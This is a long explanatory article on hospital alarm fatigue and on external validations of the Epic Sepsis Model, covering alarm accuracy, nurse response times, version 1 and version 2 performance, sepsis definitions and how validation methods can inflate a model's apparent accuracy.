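Nearly all the heart rate alarms in intensive care were correct, but almost none were useful. On the ward, only about 14 of 1,431 alarms needed action. The researchers preferred to film patients with many alarms, so these proportions may not apply to a typical patient.

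Klopfenstein and colleagues use a stricter definition, based on an international standard for medical devices. An alarm is actionable only if staff intervene within a set time to counteract a patient's decline. Examining the patient or moving a misplaced sensor doesn't count. An alarm that led a nurse to call a colleague over for a second opinion would therefore be actionable under the Philadelphia definition but not the Berlin one. Such differences could help explain why *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) cites estimates of the nonactionable share ranging from 72% to 99%.

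### Do useless alarms slow nurses down?

In a 2015 study, one of the few to have timed nurses' responses to alarms, Bonafide and colleagues mounted up to six cameras in each room and recorded 40 patients and 36 nurses for 210 hours. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to enter or to look in through a door or window. They also counted how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

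Nurses took longer to respond when that number was high. In intensive care, the modelled response time was 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms, 5.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, the modelled times were 7.7, 11.5 and 15.6 minutes. In the raw ward data, however, the median response was shortest in the group with the most alarms, at 8.3 minutes, though a quarter of the alarms in that group went unanswered for almost an hour or more. If ward nurses were tiring of the alarms, this lengthened their slowest responses but not their typical one.

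The study's design can show only an association. A nurse may respond slowly because she is busy with another patient, or because she has just checked the child and knows that a loose sensor keeps setting off the monitor. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. The same objection applies to the one similar result that Bonafide and colleagues cite, from adults after orthopaedic surgery, where nurses responded more slowly to low-oxygen alarms from the quarter of patients with the most alarms.

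A larger study from the same hospital did adjust for several of these factors. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the team filmed 100 patients and 38 nurses for 551 hours. Nurses responded faster if they had only one patient, if they had less than a year's experience, if they had already responded to an alarm from the same child, or if no family member was present. They responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. McKnight's, a trade publication for long-term care, reports that response times grew by 15% with each hour of the shift, from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 in the eighth.

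But Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference this time to how quickly nurses responded. That is a serious problem for the simple account of alarm fatigue, because the smaller study had found such a link. The slowing over a shift might still reflect a build-up of alarms, but it might equally reflect ordinary tiredness or the tasks that pile up late in the day.

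The best evidence that false alarms change how people respond comes from the laboratory. Bonafide and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which people quickly learned to ignore alarms, or to answer them more slowly, when many were false. The experimenters controlled how reliable the alarms were, so the unreliability must have caused the change. The experiments can't establish how large the effect is among trained nurses whose patients may die. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found only two that used laboratory tasks, some with university students as participants.

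### Deaths and surveys

The argument that alarms harm patients usually begins with figures from the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals and issued a warning about alarms in April 2013. According to ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, the warning drew on 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) adds that a database at the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recorded more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years.

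Many of the 98 alarm-related events involved problems other than alarm fatigue. According to the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert, Issue 50*, staff had wrongly turned the alarm off in 36 of them, and the alarm was not audible everywhere it needed to be in 25. The alarm system was absent or inadequate in 30, so those patients may have had too few alarms. The document names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it. It also cautions against drawing conclusions about how often such events happen. Hospitals probably report only a fraction of them, and nobody knows how many patients the same alarms saved.

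Later papers have dropped these cautions. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version* (2026), which tests a questionnaire on alarm fatigue, describes 566 deaths as "attributed to alarm fatigue", but the 2013 press release calls them only alarm-related.

Individual cases are more convincing than the totals. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died at a well-known American hospital in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. This case shows that staff can miss a true alarm with fatal results, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether staff would have heard the alarms on a quieter unit.

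Surveys strongly suggest that nurses find alarms exhausting. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies. In one, 75% of nurses thought that alarms increased their physical exhaustion and 81% thought they added to their workload. In another, 93% reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review included studies regardless of quality, and nurses who feel overwhelmed aren't necessarily slower to reach a patient in danger.

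In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 intensive care nurses in southwest China. One had seen colleagues switch off blood pressure monitoring, which meant no alarm would sound however far the pressure fell. Others described headaches after work, dreams about alarms and colleagues who took medication to sleep. Patients also lose sleep, which Michels and colleagues count as a direct harm regardless of how staff respond.

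*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) found no significant difference in fatigue between German nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. Nurses exposed to more alarms might be expected to report more fatigue, but the survey had only 70 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect. Days worked are also a crude measure of how many alarms someone hears. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers generally accept a link between the number of alarms and fatigue but lack evidence of how strong it is.

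In experiments, unreliable alarms make people respond less, and nurses report the same effect in themselves. Some patients have died after staff missed or disabled an alarm, but nobody has shown how many deaths hospitals would prevent by reducing alarms.

### Is it reasonable to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong?

A nurse who ignores most alarms may be making good use of limited time. Spending one minute on each audible alarm would take the San Francisco nurse with two patients more than three hours of a 12-hour shift. A nurse on the Philadelphia ward would have to answer about 100 alarms to find one that needed action. Answering every alarm would leave less time for giving medicines, turning patients and other work that certainly needs doing.

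In the larger Philadelphia study, nurses took about seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable. The hospital's researchers concluded that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. If so, a long average response time isn't a sign of danger, because most of the delay is on alarms that needed no response.

I accept this as a defence of the nurses, but not of the alarms. An average of under a minute can include an occasional long delay, which may be enough to kill a patient. The nurses' skill also depended on knowing the patient, because the system gave them very little other information. In the 2015 study, the text message to the nurse's phone contained only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse covering a colleague's break would have had almost no basis for choosing between alarms.

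If ignoring most alarms is reasonable, urging nurses to be more vigilant will probably achieve little. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) tested written guidance for intensive care nurses. The share of alarms that received an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, so more than half still did not. Because the study was a before-and-after comparison, other changes on the units could have contributed to the rise.

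A nurse can often dismiss a monitor alarm by glancing at the patient or the trace, but this is harder with a model alert, because a patient expected to deteriorate in eight hours may still look well. Direct measurements of how staff respond to model alerts would therefore be valuable. Xie and colleagues cite a survey of whether staff intended to override alerts from AI systems. It linked their trust in the system to alert fatigue and moral distress, but it recorded intentions at a single point in time, so it shows neither what staff do nor which factor causes which. Xie and colleagues add that an override does not prove fatigue, since the alert may be a duplicate or concern something the nurse already knows. The Duke nurses who generally ignored NEWS alerts may have been tired of them, or may have noticed how rarely they were right.

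### Changing limits and adding delays

The simplest remedy is to set alarm limits to suit the patient. One San Francisco patient had a lasting irregular rhythm, atrial fibrillation, and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, but the monitor's upper limit was 130. Over six days it produced 15,433 alarms for the fast heart rate and 15,296 for the rhythm that staff already knew about, or 211 an hour. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message. With the higher limit, however, a new problem that pushed the rate to 145 would no longer set off an alarm.

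Changing the default alarm settings for a whole unit saves nurses from adjusting every monitor, but it may not be enough. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (2016) describes a pilot project in a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit. The team turned off several rhythm alarms, lowered the volume of others and added a 10-second delay to the low-oxygen alarm, and the nurses received training. As the title indicates, these changes did not do enough to improve alarm fatigue. Klopfenstein and colleagues say it is still unknown whether cutting nonactionable alarms reduces fatigue.

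Briefly delaying alarms prevents those that would have stopped by themselves. In the Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, and a 30-second delay would have prevented nearly all of them. The other 72,000 or so alarms would have sounded half a minute later, which could matter for a baby who had stopped breathing. A series of brief dips in oxygen might also be a warning sign.

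The right delay depends on the type of alarm. Some of the San Francisco monitors were set to detect a shift in part of the heart's electrical trace that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. The shift must last at least a minute to meet the definition, but 91% of these alarms ended sooner, so a one-minute delay would have removed them with almost no loss of accuracy. For ventricular tachycardia, a 10-second delay would have removed 143 of the 168 true alarms and kept all 12 that lasted long enough to treat, but staff would have been alerted to a possible cardiac arrest 10 seconds later.

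### Better signals and software that recognises false alarms

Electrodes and sensors that stay in place should reduce technical alarms. There were 791,632 technical alarms in San Francisco, and 79% were silent messages about a noisy signal or a single failed lead. The remaining 21% made up as much as 43% of the alarms staff heard, if all of them made a sound. This group included disconnected lines and blood pressure cuff faults as well as loose electrodes, so better electrodes could remove only some of them.

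Staff set off many alarms while moving or washing a patient. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017) found that nurses were already in the room for 35% of critical alarms in a newborn intensive care unit. Pausing the sound during care would spare everyone the noise, as long as the sound came back on automatically.

Software can also check an alarm before it sounds. If one ECG lead shows a chaotic rhythm but another shows a normal heartbeat, movement probably caused the chaotic signal. If the monitor reports that the heart has stopped but the blood pressure still rises and falls with each beat, the heart has not stopped. Drew and colleagues' reviewers reasoned this way, and they could settle 94% of cases from the seven available ECG leads alone. The bedside screen showed only two of those leads, and sometimes neither was the one clean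 lead.

Software that filters out false alarms risks silencing a true one. In 2015 PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings, ran a competition to write software that recognises false rhythm alarms. The scoring rule penalised silencing a true alarm five times as heavily as letting a false one through. The San Francisco alarms can illustrate the risk, using a hypothetical filter that removes 80% of false alarms and 2% of true ones.

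| Alarm | True | False | False alarms removed per true alarm lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 107 | 51 | 19 |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 260 | 531 | 82 |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 502 | 3,352 | 267 |
| Pause in heartbeat | 272 | 1,963 | 289 |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 224 | 4,135 | 738 |
| Ventricular bradycardia (slow rhythm) | 40 | 1,219 | 1,219 |

The same filter has a much worse trade-off between false alarms removed and true alarms lost for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood, than for the slower rhythms. A hospital could leave that alarm unfiltered and filter the others. Weighting each lost true alarm five times as heavily as a false one would not protect patients by itself. For ventricular tachycardia, silencing every alarm would add 5 × 502, or 2,510, penalty points, while leaving them all on would add 3,352. A developer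 who minimized the penalty on these data would therefore switch the alarm off altogether, even for the episodes that ended in death. A hospital should first set a maximum share of true alarms that the filter may lose for each rhythm, and then consider how many false ones it removes.

Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave alarms that are correct but useless, such as most of the heart rate alarms in Philadelphia. Removing those requires software that predicts whether staff will need to act. Klopfenstein and colleagues found no public dataset that routinely records whether staff needed to act, so they wrote rules to infer it from changes in drugs and breathing support soon after each alarm. Researchers can use the rules to label millions of alarms without watching video, but the rules miss actions that staff don't record promptly, such as repositioning a patient.

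### What the Joint Commission requires

The Joint Commission made alarm safety a national goal in 2014. According to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Joint Commission 2014 National Patient Safety Goals released*, hospitals first had to make alarm safety a priority and identify their most important alarms, with a second phase from January 2016. A new set of goals replaced the old ones in January 2026, but OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) reports that the new set added no requirements.

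The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) require hospitals to decide which alarms are most important to manage. Hospitals must consider the risk to patients if nobody responds, their own record of incidents and whether each alarm is needed or merely adds to noise and fatigue. They must also have written policies on suitable settings, when staff may disable an alarm, and who may change the limits or turn them off. The goal doesn't set a maximum number of alarms, a minimum share that must be actionable or a target for response times.

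A separate requirement on patient deterioration obliges hospitals to have written criteria for early warning signs and for how staff should respond, but not to create a rapid response team. A prediction model could form part of those criteria, but the requirement does not specify how accurate the model must be or how many alerts it may send.

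## What happened when the Epic Sepsis Model was tested outside its maker's data?

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented example of a hospital model that performed worse in outsiders' tests than in its developer's own. Epic Systems released the first version in 2018, according to Wong and colleagues. That version was a penalised logistic regression, which keeps the weights on a patient's data small to reduce the influence of chance patterns in the training records. Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

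The model runs inside Epic's record system, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, including the University of Michigan's, where Karandeep Singh chaired a committee overseeing the use of machine learning. Epic had told customers that the model was highly accurate, but Singh found no independent evidence for this.

### The 2021 study at Michigan

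In June 2021, Singh's team published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. An external validation tests a model on patients from a hospital whose data its developers did not use. The team examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, far below Epic's figures.

The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but only 843 of them involved sepsis, a PPV of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of all cases. Singh said that staff would have to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation gives 15 for what seems to be the same rule, but the study's counts support Singh's figure. If staff instead evaluated patients every time the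 score reached 6, they would have to make 109 evaluations to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

The researchers also asked whether the model found patients whom doctors were slow to treat. They counted antibiotics as timely if the patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed received timely antibiotics anyway. We can use this figure to fill in the rest of this table for the 2,552 septic patients.

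| | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Not flagged | about 1,025 | about 684 | 1,709 |
| **Total** | **about 1,685** | **about 867** | **2,552** |

The model flagged about 39% of the sepsis patients whom doctors treated promptly and about 21% of those they did not treat promptly. Some cases are probably easier for both doctors and software to recognize, but the model was still weakest where doctors most needed help. It flagged 38 hospital stays for each of the 183 patients it might have helped. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes those 183 as 7% of the cases that clinicians missed, but they were 7% of all sepsis cases.

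### Did the model follow the doctors?

Singh blamed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures mainly on how Epic had defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh said Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but that its analysis wasn't wrong.

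One likely reason for the first version's poor results, according to Wong and colleagues, is that it used antibiotics as a predictor. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 14:00, and the recorded order pushes the patient's score above the threshold at 14:15. If blood tests confirm organ failure at 18:00 and a researcher dates the sepsis from then, the model appears to have given nearly four hours' warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

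A second Michigan team tested how much this mattered, using the scores the model had already produced for 77,000 hospitalised adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports the results for three sets of scores.

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
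| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The model performed better than Epic had reported when researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay, but hardly better than guessing when they used only scores from before the blood culture. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspects that some of the data the model uses reflect doctors' suspicion of sepsis.

These figures do not prove that antibiotic orders caused the problem. Patients are usually less ill before anyone orders a culture, and their records contain fewer test results, so they are harder for any model to rank. Whatever the cause, the first version gave doctors almost no information before they suspected sepsis, when a warning would have been most useful.

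### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study. In a statement that Jercich quotes, the company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning a hospital should carry out before using the model. It said their low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alerts. It said each health system must balance missed cases against false alerts for each kind of user. Epic added that a lower threshold would flag some patients who were deteriorating for reasons other than sepsis, and that customers had "complete transparency" into the model.

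The argument about the threshold is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. It could not have changed the AUROC, which covers every threshold. A threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and two Houston hospitals later used it for live alerts on Epic's recommendation.

Epic also argued that the model was meant to catch patients whose sepsis is hard to recognise, and that in live use it would probably have identified the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Finding even a few such patients could save lives, but staff would have had to act on those alerts while also receiving thousands of false ones.

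Epic also defended the model by pointing to results for patients. A spokesperson said that the system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked it to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. In September 2021, Epic (2021) publicised a study from MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, in which emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes when staff could see the model's warnings. After the second Michigan study, the company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that organisations using the same model in other workflows had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. They had also reported giving antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, without using more of them.

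Outcomes can improve after a hospital introduces a model with a poor AUROC, because the hospital often also trains its staff and changes who responds to sepsis, and those changes may help patients. The outcome studies therefore do not show that the Michigan researchers measured accuracy wrongly.

Epic gave a similar reply in 2023 to a study of adults admitted to five hospitals in one health system. The researchers found that the model was more accurate than three simpler tools at its highest thresholds, but it missed more cases than some of them and its alerts often came long after clinicians had responded. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the study had shown its model to be the most accurate of those tested, and it attributed the late alerts to a threshold several points above the one most of its customers used. In 2021 it had objected that Michigan's threshold was too low. Both objections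 may be correct, but together they suggest that a hospital could not easily get alerts that were both early and mostly right.

### Hospitals with sicker patients

Patrick Lyons and colleagues investigated why the first version worked better in some places than others. They studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network between January 2020 and June 2022. Accuracy was lower at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several health conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

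The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very ill. A cancer patient, for example, may have a fast pulse, a fever and abnormal blood tests without having sepsis. They conclude that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. But sepsis is also rarer in those hospitals, which lowers the PPV, so a higher AUROC may not mean that a larger share of alerts are correct.

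The study can't show which of the three factors mattered most. It compared only nine hospitals, and those that treat more cancer patients probably also see more sepsis. It also covered the pandemic. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* (2021) reports that alerts jumped during that period even though hospitals had fewer patients.

Tuttle and colleagues report that AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations of the model's first version. The lowest is slightly worse than guessing and the highest matches the top of Epic's own range, so a hospital could not have predicted how well the model would work there.

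### Late alerts in Houston's emergency departments

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the first version on 145,885 visits in 2023 to two emergency departments in Houston. The model raised alerts in 7,183 visits, or 4.9%. Of those patients, 2,253 had sepsis at some point during their stay, a PPV of 31%. About half of the 2,253 alerts came after the sepsis had begun, so the PPV is less of an improvement on Michigan's 12% than it looks.

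The model did far worse at predicting sepsis within six hours of an alert, the window Epic recommends. Only 550 of the alerts were correct, a PPV of 7.6%. The researchers report a sensitivity of 14.7%, but that figure excludes 1,703 septic patients whose alerts came outside the window. With those patients included, the model gave a timely alert for only about 10% of the 5,433 septic patients. The median lead time was zero.

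The score may not have caused all of the delay. An alert appeared only when a doctor or nurse opened the patient's chart, so the score could cross the threshold some time before anyone saw an alert. The alerts could also prompt staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

Ostermayer and colleagues think the model probably performed poorly in part because their patients, who were 59% Hispanic and 26% Black, differed from those Epic used to build it. They did not report the model's accuracy separately for each group, so this explanation remains untested.

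### What Epic changed in version 2

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* dates the release to November 2022.

The new version replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, which can account for how measurements combine. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ failure. The company said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.

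The other major change was local retraining, in which Epic's customers refit the model on their own patients' records. Epic recommended doing this before clinical use, according to company documents that STAT obtained and described in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The new model still uses records of medicines and procedures, so researchers still had to check whether it could identify patients with sepsis before doctors acted.

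### The 2026 test at four health systems

Wong and colleagues compared the first and second versions of the Epic Sepsis Model across 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Each system had retrained the second version on its own records. The second version produced the live alerts while the first ran silently on the same patients. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the second version caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

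| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before staff first acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median lead time (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The second version was more accurate than the first at every site and every threshold. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity ranged from 7% to 14%. The second version roughly doubled the PPV, but 74% to 87% of the stays it flagged still did not involve sepsis. Accuracy varied about as much between hospitals as between versions. The first version had a higher AUROC at its best site than the second had at Michigan.

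This time the outside results broadly agreed with Epic's own. Epic had told the researchers in an online meeting that the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites, and only Michigan's result fell below that range.

The clearest improvement was in the scores produced before doctors acted. When Wong and colleagues excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (which can show that tissues are short of oxygen), the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. In the cases the model caught, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. The new model seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the old one.

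Two features of the study could still make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers could count sepsis only in patients who eventually received antibiotics and had a culture ordered, so they missed any cases that staff never treated. Staff could also see the alerts, which may have prompted some of those orders and made the alerts look correct. Wong and colleagues note that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, and that the first version was already sending alerts at all four systems. Those facts make a large bias less likely but don't rule out a small one.

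Michigan's two studies show why a better model may not seem better to the staff who use it. Both versions wrongly flagged 17% of the stays without sepsis, but the first caught 33% of sepsis cases in the 2021 study and the second caught 60% in the later one. The share of flagged stays that had sepsis (the PPV) rose only from 12% to 13%, because sepsis was less common in the later study. The comparison is rough, since the two studies defined sepsis differently and only the later one included all emergency patients.

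### Why the same score means different things

Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and Emory needed one of 37. If each had used the other's threshold, Michigan would have missed more patients and Emory's staff would have received more alerts.

Retraining did not remove these differences, so a hospital has to choose its threshold by testing the model on its own patients. The study also can't show how much retraining helped, because all four systems had retrained the model. Tuttle and colleagues found a per-stay AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts, which had not retrained it, and this was well within the range of the four retrained models.

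Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections patients already have when they arrive than those they develop in the hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, 72% and 60% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon. The Michigan and Oregon patients also all came from large referral centres, where illness is often more complex. This fits what Lyons and colleagues found with the first version.

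Short visits can raise a per-stay AUROC, which may explain some of the difference. At Emory and MetroHealth, the median stay without sepsis lasted about five hours, less than a third of the median at Michigan.

### Patients without a blood count

The headline figures also leave out a large group of septic patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores during the first hour of a patient's evaluation unless they have a complete blood count, a routine test that measures red cells, white cells and platelets. Epic's own testing had found that early scores varied too much without it. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count, because they had no usable score before their sepsis began.

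These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, 20% at MetroHealth, 15% in Oregon and 10% at Emory. The 60% sensitivity applies only to the patients who remained. If the excluded cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and between 48% and 54% at the other three systems.

Not all of these cases should count as failures. A patient who already has sepsis on arrival cannot receive an early warning, and staff may recognise the illness without one. But a hospital that expects the model to catch 60% of its sepsis cases would find that it catches fewer. Faster blood tests could reduce this shortfall, although hospitals differ in staffing, patient numbers and laboratory access.

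### Hospitals still using version 1

Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version for live predictions in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first. Some had adopted it late, including the Houston hospitals, which switched it on in December 2022, after Epic had released its replacement.

In 2026, Epic responded to a review that pooled earlier studies of sepsis models. It told TechTarget that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models, and that an independent study at four health systems had since validated the current one. Epic is right that the old results should not count against the new model, but they still apply to organisations that use the old one. The study Epic cited also found low PPVs and large differences between hospitals, and it recommends that every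 hospital adopting the second version test it locally.

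## How can a validation study make a model look better than it is?

Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which helps explain why its first model looked better in the company's tests than at Michigan. Researchers who avoid billing codes must still choose among several definitions of sepsis, and that choice alone can change a model's AUROC by almost 0.1. Results also depend on whether staff already suspected sepsis when the model produced its scores, and on which patients or moments the researchers left out.

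### The same scores under three definitions of sepsis

No single test proves that a patient has sepsis, so researchers infer it from the health record. Sepsis-3, which Epic adopted for its second model, is the usual definition in research and requires suspected infection and organ failure. SEP-1, the basis for official quality reporting by American hospitals, uses older criteria that require organ failure and at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body, such as a fever or a fast pulse. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed the Adult Sepsis Event definition to track sepsis nationally. It requires organ failure and sustained antibiotic treatment, so it leaves out many patients whose doctors suspected an infection and soon changed their minds.

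*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. In a silent trial, a model scores live patients but staff do not see the output. Between March and August 2024, the second Epic model scored adults at nine hospitals every 15 minutes, across 198,494 encounters. The health system had trained it on about 250,000 of its own earlier encounters, using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis.

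The researchers judged the same scores against all three definitions, each with its own starting time. The starting time was the first culture or antibiotics under Sepsis-3, the point when the patient had both the signs of inflammation and organ failure under SEP-1, and the earliest qualifying culture, antibiotic or organ failure under the Adult Sepsis Event.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
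|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| Median hours from arrival to onset | 4.1 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| AUROC per stay | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median lead time (hours) | 3.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

The PPVs and lead times are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity. The model had its highest AUROC under SEP-1, although it was trained using Sepsis-3. This is probably partly because SEP-1 relies heavily on vital signs and laboratory results, which the model also uses, so a patient close to meeting the definition will tend to have a high score already. SEP-1 also puts the start of sepsis latest, which gives the model more data. Half of the Adult Sepsis Event cases began within 1.7 hours of arrival, when many test results would not have been available.

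The sepsis definition that makes the model look best depends on the measure. The model's AUROC was highest under SEP-1, but its PPV was much lower under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3, because fewer than half as many encounters met the SEP-1 criteria. A company could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 for this model, even though its AUROC was 0.85 under another definition.

Lead time also means little unless it is measured from when doctors would want to act. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alert three hours before the patient met it would have come too late to prompt them. But eight cases are few, and people reading a short case description may recognise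 sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward. The 7.0 hours also can't be subtracted from the Boston lead times, because those were measured from the first culture or antibiotics, often before a patient would meet the full definition.

### Predicting what staff already suspect

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes in full how Michigan researchers tested whether the first Epic model was following doctors' suspicions. For each of 77,582 hospital stays, they found when the patient met the criteria for sepsis, if they did, and when antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test was first ordered. They took this first order as a sign that someone suspected sepsis. They discarded every score from after the earlier of the two times, then used each stay's highest remaining score to calculate the AUROC.

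Suppose a patient scores 3 at 10:00, 4 at 11:00 and 9 at 12:00. A doctor orders a lactate test at 11:30, and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis at 14:00. At Michigan's alert threshold of 6, a conventional evaluation would credit the model with a warning two hours ahead. Under the Kamran method, only scores from before the test was ordered count. The highest of those is 4, so the case would be recorded as a miss.

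This cut-off removed a lot of the model's apparent success, because in 85% of septic stays staff had ordered at least one of the four before the patient met the criteria. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 and the sensitivity from 38% to 20%.

A result of 0.47 is worse than guessing, which is odd for a sepsis model, and the study's method may be partly responsible. Septic patients typically met the criteria about five hours after admission, and the cut-off often came sooner. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, and those who never had one of the four orders kept all their scores, so they had many more chances of a high one. Do and colleagues found the same kind of bias in their Berlin data. The model's true performance before treatment may therefore have been a little better than 0.47, though still poor.

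Kamran and colleagues also examined whether the model had too little data before treatment. Septic patients' records contained a median of 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when the patients met the criteria. The researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. More than half of the Epic model's drop may therefore have come from predicting earlier with less information. The rest probably came from losing clues to what doctors suspected.

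The Boston researchers applied this method to the second Epic model. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. It did not fall when they used blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics as the cutoff instead.

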